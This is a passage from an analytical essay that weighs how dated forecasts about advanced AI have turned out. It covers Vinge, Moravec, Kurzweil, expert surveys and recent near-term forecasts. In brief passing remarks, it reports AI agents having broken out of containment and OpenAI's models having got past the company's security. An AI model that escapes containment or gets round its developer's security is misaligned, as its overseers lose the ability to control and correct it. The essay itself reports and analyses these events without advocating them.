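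The model also assumes death is the worst possible outcome, so it leaves out the possibility that superintelligence would let a few people dominate everyone else. Waiting looks harmful in the model because nothing else is expected to cure aging soon. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could justify waiting as long as fifty years.

Finally, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which he concedes would amount to a ban. This condition would delay superintelligence if most people eventually came to trust the technology, and prevent it if they never did.

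## How have the dated forecasts turned out?

A pause just before AI becomes dangerous works only if somebody can tell how close that moment is. People have been predicting dates for advanced AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how accurate such forecasts are.

### Dates that came too soon

The field's pioneers often predicted advances far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky was quoted as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists all three predictions.

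Good made a more careful forecast in 1965. He thought it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nobody did, so the forecast failed by his own criterion. But a forecaster who puts the chance at just over one half should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence about Good's judgment. It is even weaker evidence about his argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on a date.

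Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed the older record in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They studied five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and explicit models did better than expert judgment. The dates experts predicted looked much like those from non-experts and those that had already failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would soon reach their limits, fared better in the review than the enthusiasts.

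In an earlier analysis of 95 dated predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions came from different decades, so this is a bad sign for their reliability. A forecaster who always expects AI in twenty years postpones the date by a year every year without learning from the time that has passed.

### Moravec's hardware arrived before the intelligence

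The roboticist Hans Moravec based his dates on hardware. In 1988 he put the power of the human brain at about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Both came early. An American supercomputer could perform 12 trillion operations per second at its peak in 2000, and a $700 graphics card could perform 11 trillion in 2017. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain to about 100 trillion and expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s, and a $2,000 graphics card got there in 2025. (The peak speed of a graphics chip isn't quite what he was counting, but it is close enough for a forecast of this kind.)

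He also expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, but that forecast failed. The hardware was ready by his own first estimate, but nobody knew how to program it. Vinge had thought software would probably lag behind hardware because it would take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

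Even the hardware may not have caught up with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which is one million to ten million times Moravec's later figure. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, a $2,000 card will reach that range 34 to 40 years after one reached Moravec's figure. Most participants at the 1992 workshop Vinge described accepted a forecast of hardware parity in ten to forty years. That forecast has already come true if Moravec's figure is correct, but it will probably miss by decades if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right.

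### Vinge's window closes in 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. A colleague, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying much the same for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." It did not occur before 2005, and four years remain until 2030.

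The chance that the second bound will hold depends on what Vinge meant by "surprised." He might have meant a 90% chance that the event would happen between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those years, and a 5% chance that it would happen later or never. About 4.1 of the 26 years are left, so 14 of those 90 percentage points remain, compared with 5 for later or never. Someone who knew only that the event hadn't happened yet would then give it a 74% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If Vinge meant 80% inside the window and 10% after it, the chance is 56%.

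As of late 2026, AI is better at mathematics than nearly everyone. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November that brought a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic complexity.

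Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's October results. Tim Santens had considered one of them, known as Quasi-Riemann, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick, which Sauer had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. So the model was using techniques that people had invented, in ways their inventors had missed.

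VentureBeat reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. METR found that people are still ahead of AI at designing evaluations and in the most important parts of model training. AI has therefore passed Vinge's criterion in some kinds of intellectual work, but not in all of them. The runaway that Vinge called the essence of the singularity has not happened yet. The recent acceleration at Anthropic could be the start of one, or a one-time gain.

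Vinge's forecast is harder to judge because another of his routes would have counted people whose links to computers were so close that they could "reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old high school student who produced solutions to open conjectures with an AI pipeline run from a laptop. The student and the laptop together might qualify, but Vinge evidently required much more than a perfect test score. He thought that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get one on any written intelligence test in 1993, and he didn't count that as the singularity.

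Vinge also listed symptoms that the singularity was approaching. The clearest was automation of higher and higher-level jobs, ending in "true technological unemployment". That hasn't happened, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effects on employment or GDP so far. Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace quickly, which seems true of ideas about AI but is hard to measure.

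It helps that Vinge wrote his criterion down, because people tend to revise theirs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago skeptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson is impatient with people who say nobody ever doubted AI could do these things and then name a new test. The complaint is fair, but those skeptics were describing warning signs, which can appear on time and still leave the date of the event uncertain.

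### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation, and 2045 for the singularity. Neither forecast has been resolved yet.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has a definite test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by then, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Machines have already passed easier versions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test, but Kurzweil looks more likely to win than he did when he made the bet.

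Kurzweil's 2045 forecast will be difficult to score even in 2045. His criterion was that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

Kurzweil's earlier predictions were hard to score because they were vague enough for people to disagree sincerely about whether they had come true. He judged that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct. But when Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to grade predictions for that year from one of his books, the volunteers judged a little under half correct.

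### How the expert surveys moved

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the same team asks hundreds of researchers nearly the same questions each time. Grace's team has run four rounds. The table shows the date by which respondents to the first three rounds gave each of two milestones a 50% chance of happening, assuming science continues without serious disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines outperform humans at every task | Years away | All occupations automatable |
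| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the first change as a timeline about eight years shorter. Six of those years had passed between surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. It then moved another 12 or 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, depending on how the team calculates the 2022 figure. The obvious cause is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. The sample also changed. AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, and only 15% of the people it contacted took part.

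The forecast date for automating all occupations moved about 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Because the forecast can change by decades in a year or two, it is probably based on little evidence.

AI Impacts' summary of the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, because a forecaster who could foresee the next revision would make it now. Three revisions in the same direction are consistent with a bias but too few to prove one.

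The expected wait shrank by 21 years over seven years, a very different pattern from the one Armstrong and Sotala found. If researchers had still said "in 45 years" in 2023, their date would have been 2068.

AI has already reached some of the milestones, earlier than respondents expected. The 2016 respondents thought AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. Todd reports that in the fourth survey, sent out in December 2024, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

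Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom first reported the survey in 2014, but its dates are earlier than those machine-learning researchers gave in 2016 and close to those they gave in 2023. The survey set a lower bar, asking only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and some of its respondents already took an interest in the subject. Part of the apparent shift in expert opinion is therefore a difference between groups of experts.

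Other forecasting methods now give earlier dates than the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, finds that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s.

### Less than 1% by 2043, three years on

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. Nobody can score the forecast until then, but three years of evidence bear on each condition. The judgments in the last column are rough.

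| Condition | Their estimate | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 60% | Not complete, but much closer |
| Learning faster than humans | 40% | Met where a computer can check the answers |
| Under $25 an hour | 16% | Probably met for many tasks AI can already do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not met |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Under way, with record investment |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Delays of weeks |
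| No derailment by AI itself | 90% | Delays of weeks |
| No derailment by war, pandemic or depression | 60% together | None so far |

The second condition is now much closer to being met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that people learn many skills over years, from one piece of feedback after another, and they thought computers would need new ways to simulate that experience or run it in parallel. Reinforcement learning now provides parallel experience in mathematics and programming by training on thousands of problems at once. It is unproven for skills where feedback is slow, such as running a company.

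Their lowest estimate, for cost, has held up worst. They based it on the brain, and considered it 80% likely that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. Frontier models can run on a handful of chips. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 12,500 to 125,000 times less than their estimate for the brain, so today's models are near or below the bottom of the range. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip an hour, the eight chips would cost $24 an hour, and they could usually serve many people at once. A system that makes hundreds of attempts at a hard problem costs far more, and these models still can't do every job. But for a lot of office work, the claim that human-level performance would need roughly as much computing power as the brain now looks doubtful.

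If AI needs less computing, it also needs fewer chip factories, so progress on the third condition makes the fifth more likely to be met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy if AGI required around 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it required a billion. TSMC alone processes more than 100,000 wafers a month, counting every kind of chip.

None of the derailments Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered has happened on the scale they had in mind. China has not invaded Taiwan, no new pandemic has stopped research, and the fall in AI shares has not become a depression. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic ended within weeks. OpenAI's models caused a delay by getting past the company's security, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had imagined AI causing one by warning people to slow down.

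Raising the five technical estimates to 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 80%, while leaving the derailment estimates unchanged, would increase the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. The derailments would then account for about half of the remaining doubt. These replacement estimates are invented, and a reader who expects robots to stay clumsy would choose lower ones.

The mathematical results do not refute them, however. They expected "stunning advancements" over the following twenty years, and they listed things that would not count as transformative by the contest's standard, including language models that read and write as well as people. Their essay is therefore consistent with most of the developments of 2026.

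### Eighteen months of forecasts

The essays and surveys above mostly concern distant dates. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared near-term forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

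| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
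| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still badly underestimated progress in mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind by the end of 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was more accurate than almost any other forecast, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

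He explains two of his mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores as if progress were linear. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in half a year, a straight line gives 10% after two years from the start. If the score doubles every half year, it reaches 32%. (The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%.)

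The forecasts were not all wrong in the same direction. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Other evaluations are more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They were also about right on a test of machine-learning research, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test called Cybench. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026, so people who weighed the available information differently could make a good forecast.

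Forecasters also seem to learn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in the spring of 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters now expected the fastest progress, although Todd found their forecasts among the slowest over the whole period. All three groups still expected AI to manage tasks of only 3 to 3.5 hours at that success rate by the end of the year, and by Todd's count it had reached three hours while the survey was still under way.

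AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. It tracks the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. But the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd would call it a little optimistic. Prominent predictions are probably also bolder than the ones people make in surveys.

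### The forecasts that people remember

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects only predictions that are false or still open, so the 100% failure rate among its closed entries isn't evidence of how AI forecasters perform in general. Successful forecasts are also more likely to be revisited. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* has Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, evaluate his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Few magazines would ask a forecaster to evaluate an essay that had been forgotten.

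Some forecasts will be right by luck alone. Suppose sixty people with no knowledge of AI each pick a different year between 1981 and 2040. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, one of them will be exactly right and four more will be within two years. People will ask those five for their next prediction and forget the other 55. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the mathematical results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one success doesn't show that his next date will be any better than Marcus's.

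Forecasters also choose what to report about their own track records. Allyn-Feuer's essay with Sanders lists correct calls on COVID-19, its vaccines, the Hyperloop and self-driving cars, then mentions without details that other predictions "didn't pan out as well". This is more candid than most such lists, but readers still can't work out a success rate from it.

A fairer test fixes the list of tasks in advance. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists five tasks that AI had an estimated 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five that it had an estimated 20% chance of doing. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the first five and one of the second. Although ten tasks is a small sample, doing all ten would be a sign that the forecast underestimated AI, and doing only one or two would be a sign that it overestimated AI.

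### Wrong dates and prevention

The early enthusiasts named dates that were too soon, and recent forecasters mostly expected too little progress. Neither error shows whether advanced AI can be stopped. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century because nobody knew how to build it, though no government had forbidden it. The forecasters of 2025 underestimated how fast companies would move when almost nobody was trying to stop them. Both groups misjudged how likely advanced AI was to arrive in a given year without serious restraint, so we can't infer from their errors how far restraint could have lowered that chance.

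The recent error affects how much time is available for a ban. If governments would need ten years to negotiate and build an effective one, a 2023 respondent who trusted the median date of 2047 could think they had 24 years to do it. With a date of 2030, they would have had only seven.

Very few forecasts can test whether AI can be prevented, because very few are about attempts to prevent it. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that is, from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. He said humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. His deadline will have been wrong if governments bring AI under control in 2030, but it can't be tested if they never try.
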